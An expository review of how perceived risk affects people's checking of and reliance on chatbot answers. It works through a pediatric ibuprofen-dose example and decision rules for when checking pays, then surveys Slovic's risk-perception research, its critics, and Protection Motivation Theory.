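# How perceived risk shapes checking of and reliance on AI outputs

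## What risk, checking and reliance mean, and when checking is worth it

Perceived risk is a person's own judgment of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Anyone who uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes such judgments, if only half consciously, because a wrong output often looks like a right one. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more. They sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce a plausible statement that is false or that its source does not support. The reader has to decide whether to check the statement, use it or drop it. Two older lines of research bear on that decision. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s why people's sense of a danger differs from the statistics, and automation researchers have studied when pilots, sailors and plant operators follow a machine they cannot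 fully oversee.

### A question about a dose

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen syrup to give a feverish child who weighs 30 kg. The syrup contains 100 mg in every 5 ml, and the chatbot answers 15 ml. That makes 300 mg, a conversion that also appears in a test for nurses in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* It works out at 10 mg per kilogram, the top of the usual range for a single dose. The answer is right, but the parent does not know that. People ask such questions every day. In AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), a 42-year-old Texan describes asking ChatGPT instead of her doctor about symptoms from her weight-loss injections.

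Risk here means the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity, usually by multiplying the two. If there is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would cost the equivalent of 500 euros (an emergency visit, a lost day's work, a miserable child), the risk is 25 euros. A 1% chance of losing 2,500 euros is the same risk, though few people would feel that the two are equal. The stakes are what the parent and child could lose if the decision is wrong, however likely that is.

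Measured risk is an estimate from data. In the summer of 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (*User Beware*, 2026) gave six chatbots, mostly in their free versions, three cases of patients with failing kidneys. They compared the chatbots' antibiotic doses with a consensus they drew from the literature and their own clinical experience. Agreement averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for Google's Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. The same chatbot, given the same prompt three times, often gave different doses. These were hard cases on which experts themselves give ranges, and the models are more than a year old, so nobody should assume the 63% holds for a children's syrup. The parent also can't look up a single error rate for "AI", because the rate varies with the system, the task and even the attempt.

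The parent instead has a perceived risk, which may be a number, a rating, or only a feeling that the answer looks fine. It can be higher or lower than the measured figure. The psychologist Paul Slovic traced many such gaps to qualities of a hazard other than its death toll, such as how much dread it arouses.

### Doubting, checking and relying

A parent who senses risk can respond in several ways, which research on AI often treats as the same. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes them. Skepticism is recognizing that a particular output may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking the output against another source or one's own work, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is letting the output determine one's decision or action.

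None of these steps guarantees the next. The parent may doubt the 15 ml dose, but find the pharmacy closed and give it anyway. Verification can also fail. If the chatbot had misjudged the dose per kilogram and answered 20 ml, a parent who only recalculated whether 400 mg makes 20 ml would find the arithmetic correct and miss the error. Another parent might read the leaflet, see the lower dose there, and still give 20 ml because the fever is high. That check would reveal the error without reducing reliance. A step can also occur without the ones before it. Some people read the leaflet out of habit, without doubting the answer, and others discard the chatbot's answer without checking anything. Researchers who record only the final choice cannot distinguish these people, which is a problem because, as Blanchard and colleagues note, few studies measure skepticism itself.

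Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and exposed to harm. Reliance, by contrast, is a behavior that trust "guides, but does not completely determine", since an operator may trust a machine and still find it too much trouble to switch on.

People also rely on AI without trusting it much. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that a quarter of Americans had used AI for health information, and that only 4% of those users strongly trusted its accuracy. Those who strongly trusted it were about 1% of adults, or fewer than 3 million people, yet about 14 million adults said they had skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. Most of the 14 million must have done so without strong trust, though some may have skipped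 the visit because of cost or time rather than what the AI told them.

Trust is also easy to confuse with perceived risk, but trust concerns the machine and perceived risk concerns the situation. A parent can think well of a chatbot and still find a drug dose too serious to leave to it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that trust matters only when people are unsure how a machine will perform and its performance has consequences. When they matched the available measures of trust to the parts of a standard model, they found none for perceived risk. A study that measures trust may therefore not measure perceived risk at all.

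Overreliance is following an AI when it is wrong, underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, and calibrated reliance avoids both. Lee and See give examples of both failures with older automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to language models.

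This definition is a clear enough target, but it is a flawed way to grade individual decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that people do not know in advance which outputs are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 doses in 100 right, the parent alone would get 25 right, and the parent cannot tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. The parent's best policy is then to follow the chatbot every time, yet five of those decisions still count as overreliance under the definition. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from failing to tell, case by case, whose answer is better. This distinction matters for perceived risk because someone who only becomes warier of AI will follow it less often, but needs something more, such as a good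 check, to spot the wrong answers.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and nobody checks everything. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if the person uses a wrong output, and *c* the cost of checking. Using the output unchecked carries an expected loss of *pL*. Checking first costs *c* for certain and leaves only the errors that slip through, an expected loss of *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. The check pays when the total with it is smaller:

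$$c + p(1-q)L < pL, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p \times q \times L > c$$

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same comparison in a model of office work. In the model, the value of checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of detecting the error, times what the worker recovers by redoing the task, minus the effort of checking. The short rule above assumes instead that catching an error removes the whole loss.

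In the parent's case, with made-up figures, the chance of error is 0.05, a call to a night pharmacist would catch 80% of errors, an uncaught error would cause a loss of 500 euros, and the call would take 10 euros' worth of time and effort. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = 20 euros. That exceeds 10, so the parent should call.

Now suppose the parent believes the chance of error is only 1%. The check then seems to be worth 4 euros, so the parent skips it. The chatbot hasn't changed, so the call is still worth 20 euros, and skipping it costs the parent a net 10 euros on average. But the break-even point is a 2.5% chance of error, so a parent who guesses 3% when the truth is 5% still calls and loses nothing by the mistake. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes this point generally about sending AI answers to human review: a mistaken probability adds cost only when it leads to a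 different action from the true one. So a warning may change people's sense of risk without changing what they do, and their behavior may still be sensible.

If the pharmacist is not answering, the parent can only ask the chatbot whether it is sure, which might catch 20% of errors. With the chance of error back at 0.05, this check is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 500 = 5 euros. It still costs 10 euros, so the parent should skip it, although the risk is the same 25 euros as before. A person can see a danger accurately and still have no reason to check, so a low rate of checking is weak evidence of low perceived risk. The chance of catching an error depends on the output as much as on the person. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the burden of review depends on whether a system signals its own errors and whether reviewers can trace its citations, and that pilot projects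 report almost nothing except accuracy.

Usually more than one check is available. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) compares levels of checking in chains of AI agents by weighing the extra cost of each level against the extra loss it prevents, and the same comparison works for the parent. If reading the leaflet costs 2 euros' worth of time and catches half of the errors, it prevents 12.50 euros of expected loss. Calling the pharmacist instead would cost 8 euros more but prevent only 7.50 euros more in expected loss. The leaflet is therefore the better choice by 0.50 euros, but a researcher who measured checking only by counting phone calls would wrongly conclude that the parent was careless.

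The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the gap between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, while the effort of checking counts in full for the worker but less than a third as much for the institution. Such a worker can skip checks that the institution would want, even with accurate beliefs about the AI and no bias.

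### The cost of rejecting a right answer

Real checks can also raise false alarms, which the example has so far left out. The parent might misread the leaflet and reject a correct answer, and the harm then depends on what the parent does instead. In *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children*, Alqahtani, Shati and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 caregivers at a Saudi emergency department in 2022. Only 24.5% had given the right dose, while 35.8% had given too little, 12.1% had given too much, and 27.6% did not know. The survey did not involve AI, and nearly half of the caregivers were following a doctor's recommendation, so it does not cleanly measure guesswork. But it gives a rough idea of how accurate a parent's dose would be after rejecting a correct 15 ml with no better source to turn to.

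Let *f* be the chance that a check leads the person to reject a correct output, and *K* the loss that follows. The check now has to cover the false alarms too:

$$p \times q \times L > c + (1-p) \times f \times K$$

If there is a 10% chance that calling the pharmacist leads the parent to abandon a right answer, and losing that answer costs 150 euros, false alarms add 0.95 × 0.1 × 150 = 14.25 euros to the cost of the check. The total cost is then 24.25 euros, which exceeds the benefit of 20 euros, so the check is no longer worth making.

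Distrusting every answer doesn't solve the problem either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that rejecting every answer catches every error, which is why its model of error detection has to hold the false alarm rate fixed. But on the parent's figures, rejecting every answer avoids an expected loss of 25 euros from wrong answers while throwing away right answers worth 142.50 euros. Ibrahim and colleagues list people's confidence in their own judgment as an influence on reliance, along with the perceived correctness of the model and the payoffs.

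Rising stakes can make checking worthwhile and then, past a certain point, no longer worthwhile. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that must decide whether to act on stored information. They prove that, with an imperfect check at a low enough cost, a rising cost of error moves the best choice from going ahead, to checking, to declining without a check. The parent's figures follow the same pattern. If a wrong dose costs less than about 606 euros, the parent does best to use the answer unchecked. From there up to 11,825 euros, the call is worth making. Beyond that, the call, its false alarms and the errors it would miss cost more on average than doing without the chatbot's answer, so the parent should ignore the chatbot and skip the call. These thresholds assume that losing a right answer always costs 150 euros. That assumption favours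 ignoring the chatbot, because with a truly dangerous drug the parent's own wrong guess is dangerous too.

Perceived risk affects this calculation only through the chance of error and the size of the loss, and what people do with AI also depends on the other terms. We therefore need evidence on whether people who perceive more risk check AI outputs more, whether they rely on them less, and whether they make better decisions as a result.

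## Slovic's account of why perceived risk departs from measured risk

Paul Slovic's research grew out of American political fights in the 1970s over nuclear reactors, pesticides and industrial chemicals. Many engineers and regulators could not see why people who drove every day objected so strongly to reactors, which had a far smaller estimated death toll. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein trace their work to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who in 1969 tried to calculate how safe is safe enough. Starr assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so he could infer from past data which risks people accept. He concluded that the acceptable risk of an activity grows with about the cube of its benefit, so twice the benefit justifies about eight times the risk. He also concluded that, for the same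 benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives.

Starr's method works only if the risks society runs are the ones it wants. Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, doubted that and asked people directly. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) founded the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers find the few dimensions that summarize the ratings. The method has since been used to study subjects from bird flu to AI.

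### From thirty hazards to two dimensions

The 1978 participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and their spouses. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, motor vehicles, X-rays, smoking, vaccinations and skiing. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans, using the same list and almost the same wording.

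Some participants (33 of the 75 in 2013) judged risk, and the others judged benefit. The risk group thought about the chance of dying from each item, ordered the items by risk, gave the least risky one a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor. Motor vehicles, for example, scored 50 for risk, and the risk group wanted them 7.9 times safer, which puts the acceptable level at about 6.3.

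Finally, everyone rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it harms them, how well they understand it, how well science understands it, whether skill can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people dread it or can think about it calmly, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

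Averaging the answers gives a grid of 30 hazards by nine scales, and the scales overlap a great deal. In 2013, hazards that seemed poorly understood by the people exposed to them also tended to seem poorly understood by science, with a correlation of 0.85. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would account for such correlations. Each scale has a loading on each dimension, which here is simply its correlation with that dimension. A loading near 1 or −1 means that the scale follows the dimension closely, and a loading near 0 means that it does not. Two dimensions were enough in both years. Fox-Glassman and Weber give these loadings:

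| High end of the scale | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed harm | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old and familiar | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
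| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |
| Share of variance | 59% | 21% | 47% | 37% |

Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, slow to do harm and poorly understood. Dread risk, in the form that became standard in the 1980s, is high for hazards that people find uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, that they dread on a gut level, and whose harms and benefits fall on different people. The 1978 version of dread risk was narrower, consisting mostly of fatality, and lack of control was part of unknown risk instead. The two dimensions recur across studies, but the qualities that belong to each have varied.

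Hazards have quite different profiles. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (1985) described for general readers a later study of some 90 activities and technologies. People in the study considered dynamite deadly but fairly controllable. They thought the risks of microwave ovens were delayed and poorly known, but voluntary and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They rated nuclear power at the bad end of almost every scale.

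Dread is the main factor in explaining perceived risk. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Unknown risk predicts perceived risk less reliably. In the 2013 data, people gave lower risk ratings to less known hazards, and this effect was about as large as the upward effect of dread. Handguns and smoking, for example, are familiar and well understood, yet people rate them as very risky. Slovic's account therefore does not imply that people must fear anything new or poorly understood.

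Profiles can also change. Nuclear power was an outlier on both dimensions in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked tenth of 30 on unknown risk. It still ranked second on overall perceived risk, behind handguns. The order of the 30 risks otherwise changed little over the 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

### Lay people and experts rank the same list

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science*, made the research famous, partly through a table comparing how four groups had ranked the 30 items, with 1 as the riskiest. Three of the groups were lay people from Eugene: League members, college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and service organization. The fourth consisted of 15 professional risk assessors from around the United States.

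| | League of Women Voters | College students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The lay groups differed, with the Active Club ranking nuclear power seven places lower than the other two did. But all three ranked nuclear power well above the experts' 20th place and X-rays well below the experts' 7th. Both expose people to radiation, so a general fear of radiation cannot explain the pattern. The ratings from 2013 suggest that the explanation may lie in dread and the potential to kill many people at once. On the seven-point scales for these, nuclear power scored 5.28 and 5.97, while X-rays scored 2.49 and 2.01.

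The experts' risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with technical estimates of annual deaths, against 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Ignorance does not fully explain the difference, because lay people's own estimates of annual deaths were somewhat like the technical ones, but their risk ratings departed from those estimates. A League member could expect few deaths from nuclear power in an average year and still rank it first, because the rating also reflected how bad a disastrous year might be and how a disaster would affect future generations. The potential for disaster explained much or all of the discrepancy for nuclear power, but it mattered little for most other items on the list.

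Experts and the public have also differed on policy priorities. Bostrom recounts in *Risk Perceptions* that in 1987 experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public was most worried about chemical waste and water pollution.

Disputes about risk are partly about facts and partly about what the word "risk" should include. Two people can agree on every probability and death count and still rank hazards differently if one of them minds a thousand deaths in one accident more than a thousand deaths spread over a year. Slovic's account needs other mechanisms to explain why people also misjudge the probabilities.

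### Deaths that are easy to remember

Few people have statistics at hand when they judge a danger, so they go by what they have seen and heard. They judge an event to be frequent if examples come to mind easily, a shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. This usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but a film or a recent disaster can also make a rare danger easy to recall.

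Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe a test with 41 causes of death. Participants were told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated how many people each of the other 40 causes killed. They mostly knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. Some errors were large. Participants thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, which killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide killed as many as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. The causes they overestimated tended to be dramatic, such as tornadoes and botulism, while those they underestimated tended to kill one person at a time and to be common in nonfatal form.

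Memory may not explain the whole pattern. Bostrom lists two other habits that would also flatten people's estimates. People tend to stay too close to the first number they hear, here the 50,000, and they understate how widely quantities vary. These habits could explain why people generally overestimate rare causes, but not why they misjudged homicide so much more than an equally common but less dramatic cause of death.

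Newspapers are a plausible source of the bias. A follow-up study counted reports of death in two papers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. They also ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. After the researchers controlled for true death rates, people's estimates still correlated at 0.89 and 0.85 with the number of deaths each paper reported. Slovic and colleagues caution that the influence may also run the other way, since editors may print what readers already find important.

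A parent deciding whether to trust a chatbot's ibuprofen dose has evidence of similar quality. News outlets would report a poisoning that followed a chatbot's advice, but not a correct answer about 15 ml of syrup.

Availability can also make people feel too safe. Bad drivers get home unharmed trip after trip and conclude that they drive well. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. In one experiment, researchers showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each reason caused. One group saw a version with three branches missing, including starting and ignition problems. Their share for "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, but it only doubled, and professional mechanics did almost as badly.

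People are also too sure of judgments they make this way. Participants chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds at which they would back their answer. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, rather than the 99% those odds imply.

### One feeling behind two judgments

A hazard may also seem risky because people dislike it. Slovic and several colleagues proposed that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from one overall good or bad feeling about it, a shortcut they named the affect heuristic. This would explain why, in many surveys, people who see a large benefit in something also see a small risk in it, and vice versa. By contrast, they argue, actual risk and benefit should tend to rise together, because society bans or abandons things that are dangerous and useless.

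Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and alcohol, for risk and separately for benefit. About half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit, because people with less time to analyze must rely more on feeling.

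The inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger under time pressure, though by how much depends on the measure. Within each person's own ratings, leaving out two extreme items, the average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference was larger when the researchers tested, for each item, whether students who saw more benefit in it also saw less risk. The average correlation was then −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

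The second experiment addressed the objection that people might deliberately subtract benefits from risks and report a *net* risk, which would require no feeling. At the University of Oregon, 219 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then rated them again after reading a short text on each that covered only risk or only benefit. Among students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and its average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text gave no information about its benefits. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, changes in the rating that the text addressed correlated at −0.75 with changes in the other rating.

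Individual responses were much less consistent than that correlation suggests. The text moved the rating it was meant to move in only 50% of 657 attempts. When it did, the other rating shifted in the predicted direction 45% of the time, shifted in the opposite direction 23% of the time and did not change the rest of the time. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in about 23% of all attempts. Neither experiment measured feelings. Finucane and colleagues infer them from the way the two ratings move together, but participants might also have reasoned that a well-regulated industry with a good record is probably well run in other respects.

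In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment in two larger studies. They again found the main result, a strong inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the three technologies. One of the four predictions failed. Telling people that a technology had little benefit did not make them think it riskier.

The inverse link is not universal either. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between average risk and average benefit across their 30 items, just as Fischhoff and colleagues had found none in 1978. The choice of items probably matters, since the list includes surgery, fire fighting and motor vehicles, which people consider both very useful and quite dangerous. The procedure may matter too, since participants received long instructions to ignore benefits when judging risk, and different people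 made the two judgments. The affect heuristic thus seems to be a real tendency that is strongest in quick judgments, but people can evidently judge risk and benefit separately when a task requires it.

### Accidents as signals, and how alarm spreads

Some accidents change people's sense of risk far out of proportion to the casualties. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers. But it devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation, and increased opposition to nuclear power.

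Analysts had been modeling the societal impact of an accident that kills *N* people as *N*<sup>α</sup>. If α is 1, every death counts equally. If α is greater than 1, one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total toll. For Three Mile Island, *N* was about zero, so the model predicts almost no impact whatever the value of α. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that the formula omits an accident's signal value, which is what people infer from it about the future. A train crash may kill dozens of people without teaching the public anything new about trains, whereas a small reactor failure suggests that the operators do not fully understand the reactor and that worse may follow. Signal value is therefore highest for hazards that people both dread and think are poorly understood.

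*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, adds an account of what happens after the event. It compares news of a hazard to a signal in communications engineering, where each relay on a line may strengthen or weaken parts of the signal before passing it on. The relays here are scientists, journalists, activist groups, government agencies, friends and family. Each picks out part of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a changed message. People then act on what they have heard, by selling houses, avoiding a product or demanding new rules, and these actions have their own costs, which may spread to other companies and technologies.

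The same process can also reduce concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and a carcinogenic mold toxin in peanut butter as serious hazards that aroused little interest. The distortion can even begin with the experts. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied the pesticide ethylene dibromide in 1984, it concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater because the public was alarmed about them, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant source. As a result, the public heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air.

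Social amplification usefully describes what happened in such cases, but it makes few predictions. Kasperson and colleagues themselves called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it could ever forecast which hazards the public will react to strongly. Almost any reaction fits the framework after the fact, since a strong one counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation.

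Slovic's last mechanism is trust in the people and institutions that manage a hazard, rather than in a machine. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic described asking 103 students how each of 45 imaginary news items about a nearby nuclear plant would affect their trust in its management. Bad news affected their trust much more than good news did. The only favorable item that had a strong effect for many students described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

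Slovic gave several reasons why trust should be easier to lose than to gain. Bad events, such as an accident or a lie, are definite and visible, while good management mostly consists of days on which nothing happens, and nobody can say how many uneventful days should offset one accident. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Those who distrust an institution tend to avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

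However, the students were only predicting their own reactions, and the asymmetry does not hold equally for everyone. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall. But people with firm views for or against the technology interpreted the events to fit their views, and the asymmetry appeared mainly among people in the middle.

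### Judgment on both sides

In the 1987 paper, Slovic argued that lay people sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that technical assessments usually leave out. These concerns include whether people chose a risk, whether they can control it, and whether those who bear it also get the benefit, none of which a count of annual deaths measures. He therefore rejected the conclusion that experts see risk as it is while headlines and feelings distort the public's view.

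Slovic also held that measured risk depends on judgment. A new technology, unlike road travel, has few recorded deaths to count, so an analyst must decide which failures to consider, how they might combine and how likely each one is. Experts who do this are prone to the same overconfidence as everyone else. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true figure. None of the seven ranges contained it. Reviewers of the official US study of reactor safety were certain that it had understated the uncertainty in its estimates, but could not say by how much.

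Bostrom adds that experts have to choose what to count and how to combine it. One may look at the worst possible outcome and another at the average loss, and they will rank hazards differently even if they agree on the probabilities. Someone who counts only cancers will set different priorities from someone who also counts damage to fertility or ecosystems.

Kasperson and colleagues go further and deny that there is any "true" risk from which social reactions depart. That is hard to accept for something like a chatbot's error rate on a given set of questions. Someone who believes the rate is 1% when an audit finds 20% is mistaken, whatever their values. In the checking rule from the previous section, a person can be wrong about *p*, the chance of an error, but the loss *L* depends partly on what that person cares about. A parent can dread poisoning a child more than the average cost of an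 emergency visit would justify without having miscalculated anything.

### How much do the dimensions explain?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has been the most persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he objected that its impressive results come from averages. In the 2013 data, for instance, the two dimensions explain 60% of the variance in perceived risk across the 30 hazards, and the nine separate scales explain 82%, but each data point is the mean of many people's answers. Sjöberg found that the model explains only around 20% of the variance in individual answers. He proposed instead to predict perceived risk from a person's attitude to the technology, their general tendency to see risks everywhere and their specific fear of the hazard, and reported that these explained about 30% to 40%.

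A made-up example shows how both figures can be correct. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a part that everybody shares, with variance *S*, and a personal part, with variance *P*. Suppose also that the dimensions explain the shared part perfectly and the personal part not at all. Averaging over *n* people leaves the shared part alone but divides the variance of the personal part by *n*, so the share that the dimensions explain is

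$$\frac{S}{S + P/n}$$

If *P* is four times *S*, the dimensions explain 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in individuals' ratings. Averaging the ratings of 33 people raises that share to 1/(1 + 4/33), or about 89%, even though nothing about the people has changed.

The usual reply is that the two analyses address different questions. Slovic and his colleagues wanted to know why the public fears reactors more than X-rays. That question is about hazards, so averaging across people is a sensible way to answer it. They also recognized the limitation early, asking in the psychometric chapter how far a map made from group averages applies to one person's view of one hazard. They cited a study that sorted people into four types, some of whom saw certain activities as both risky and highly beneficial, and concluded that there was "no universal cognitive map". Fox-Glassman and Weber likewise concede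 that averages hide variation and probably make individuals look more consistent than they are. Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005), in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*, later analyzed ratings without averaging over people and found much the same dimensions, along with real differences between individuals.

This defends the paradigm as an account of public opinion. But Sjöberg's 20% is the relevant figure for why one user checks a chatbot's answer and another does not, because that is a difference between individuals. The paradigm has another weakness for both public opinion and individuals. Asking people whether they dread a hazard comes close to asking whether they think it is risky, so a strong link between the two answers may explain less than it seems to.

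In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine empirical studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or that their judgments are more accurate. The early work had serious flaws. The 15 experts in Slovic's comparison were professional risk assessors, who could not have been specialists in nuclear power, skiing, contraceptives and police work all together. In later studies, the experts also differed from the lay samples in sex, education and other characteristics that themselves affect risk ratings.

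Slovic's later research shows that this last problem is serious. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, surveyed 1,275 white and 217 nonwhite Americans. White women perceived much higher risks than white men did, while nonwhite women and men gave similar answers. White men perceived less risk than any other group. A panel of experts made up mostly of white men might therefore rate hazards as less risky than the public does even if expertise had no effect.

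Scientists also disagree with one another about risk. Bostrom reports that life scientists consider nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists do, and that university scientists see more risk in them than scientists who work as business consultants. Another study in her review found that the probability of death was a primary influence on lay people's judgments too, although the potential for catastrophe also affected them.

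A defender of Slovic can reply that his argument never depended on the experts being more accurate, and that he had collected evidence that they are overconfident. He claimed that they mean something narrower by "risk", and the correlation of 0.92 between their ratings and annual deaths supports this. Demographic differences also cannot easily explain why the experts ranked nuclear power lower than the public did but X-rays higher. Sex or education might make a group less worried in general, but that would lower both ratings. The evidence that the experts define risk differently is therefore better than the evidence that they judge it more accurately, though it still rests heavily on a questionnaire that 15 people filled in during the 1970s. None of the four groups had to act on the risks they ranked, so the table cannot show whether the people who put nuclear power first would have behaved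 more cautiously near a reactor.

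## How perceived risk is supposed to lead to caution

People can judge a hazard to be serious and still do nothing about it. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) studied this problem partly through seat belts, which fewer than 20% of American motorists wore at the time despite advertising campaigns and buzzers in cars. They suggested that leaving the belt off for any single trip could seem quite reasonable, because a fatal accident happened only about once in 3.5 million trips.

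Whether people take a precaution therefore depends on more than how dangerous they think the hazard is. Psychologists have proposed several theories of what else matters, and Protection Motivation Theory is one of the most widely used.

### Protection Motivation Theory

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain why some frightening health messages change behavior and others don't. In his 1983 revision, people make two appraisals. In the threat appraisal, they weigh how severe the harm would be and how vulnerable they are to it against the rewards of carrying on as before. In the coping appraisal, they weigh their belief that the precaution works (response efficacy) and their belief that they can carry it out (self-efficacy) against the money, time and effort it takes. They are most motivated to protect themselves when the threat seems serious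 and they believe they can take a precaution that works.

For the parent with the chatbot's answer of 15 ml of ibuprofen syrup, the precaution is checking, and the six beliefs look like this:

| Belief | Effect on motivation to check | What the parent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived severity | Raises it | How badly would a wrong dose hurt my child? |
| Perceived vulnerability | Raises it | How likely is it that this answer is wrong and we suffer for it? |
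| Rewards of carrying on | Lower it | How good would it be to give the syrup now and go back to bed? |
| Response efficacy | Raises it | Would the leaflet reveal a wrong dose? |
| Self-efficacy | Raises it | Can I find the right line and do the sum? |
| Response cost | Lowers it | How much time and trouble would it take? |

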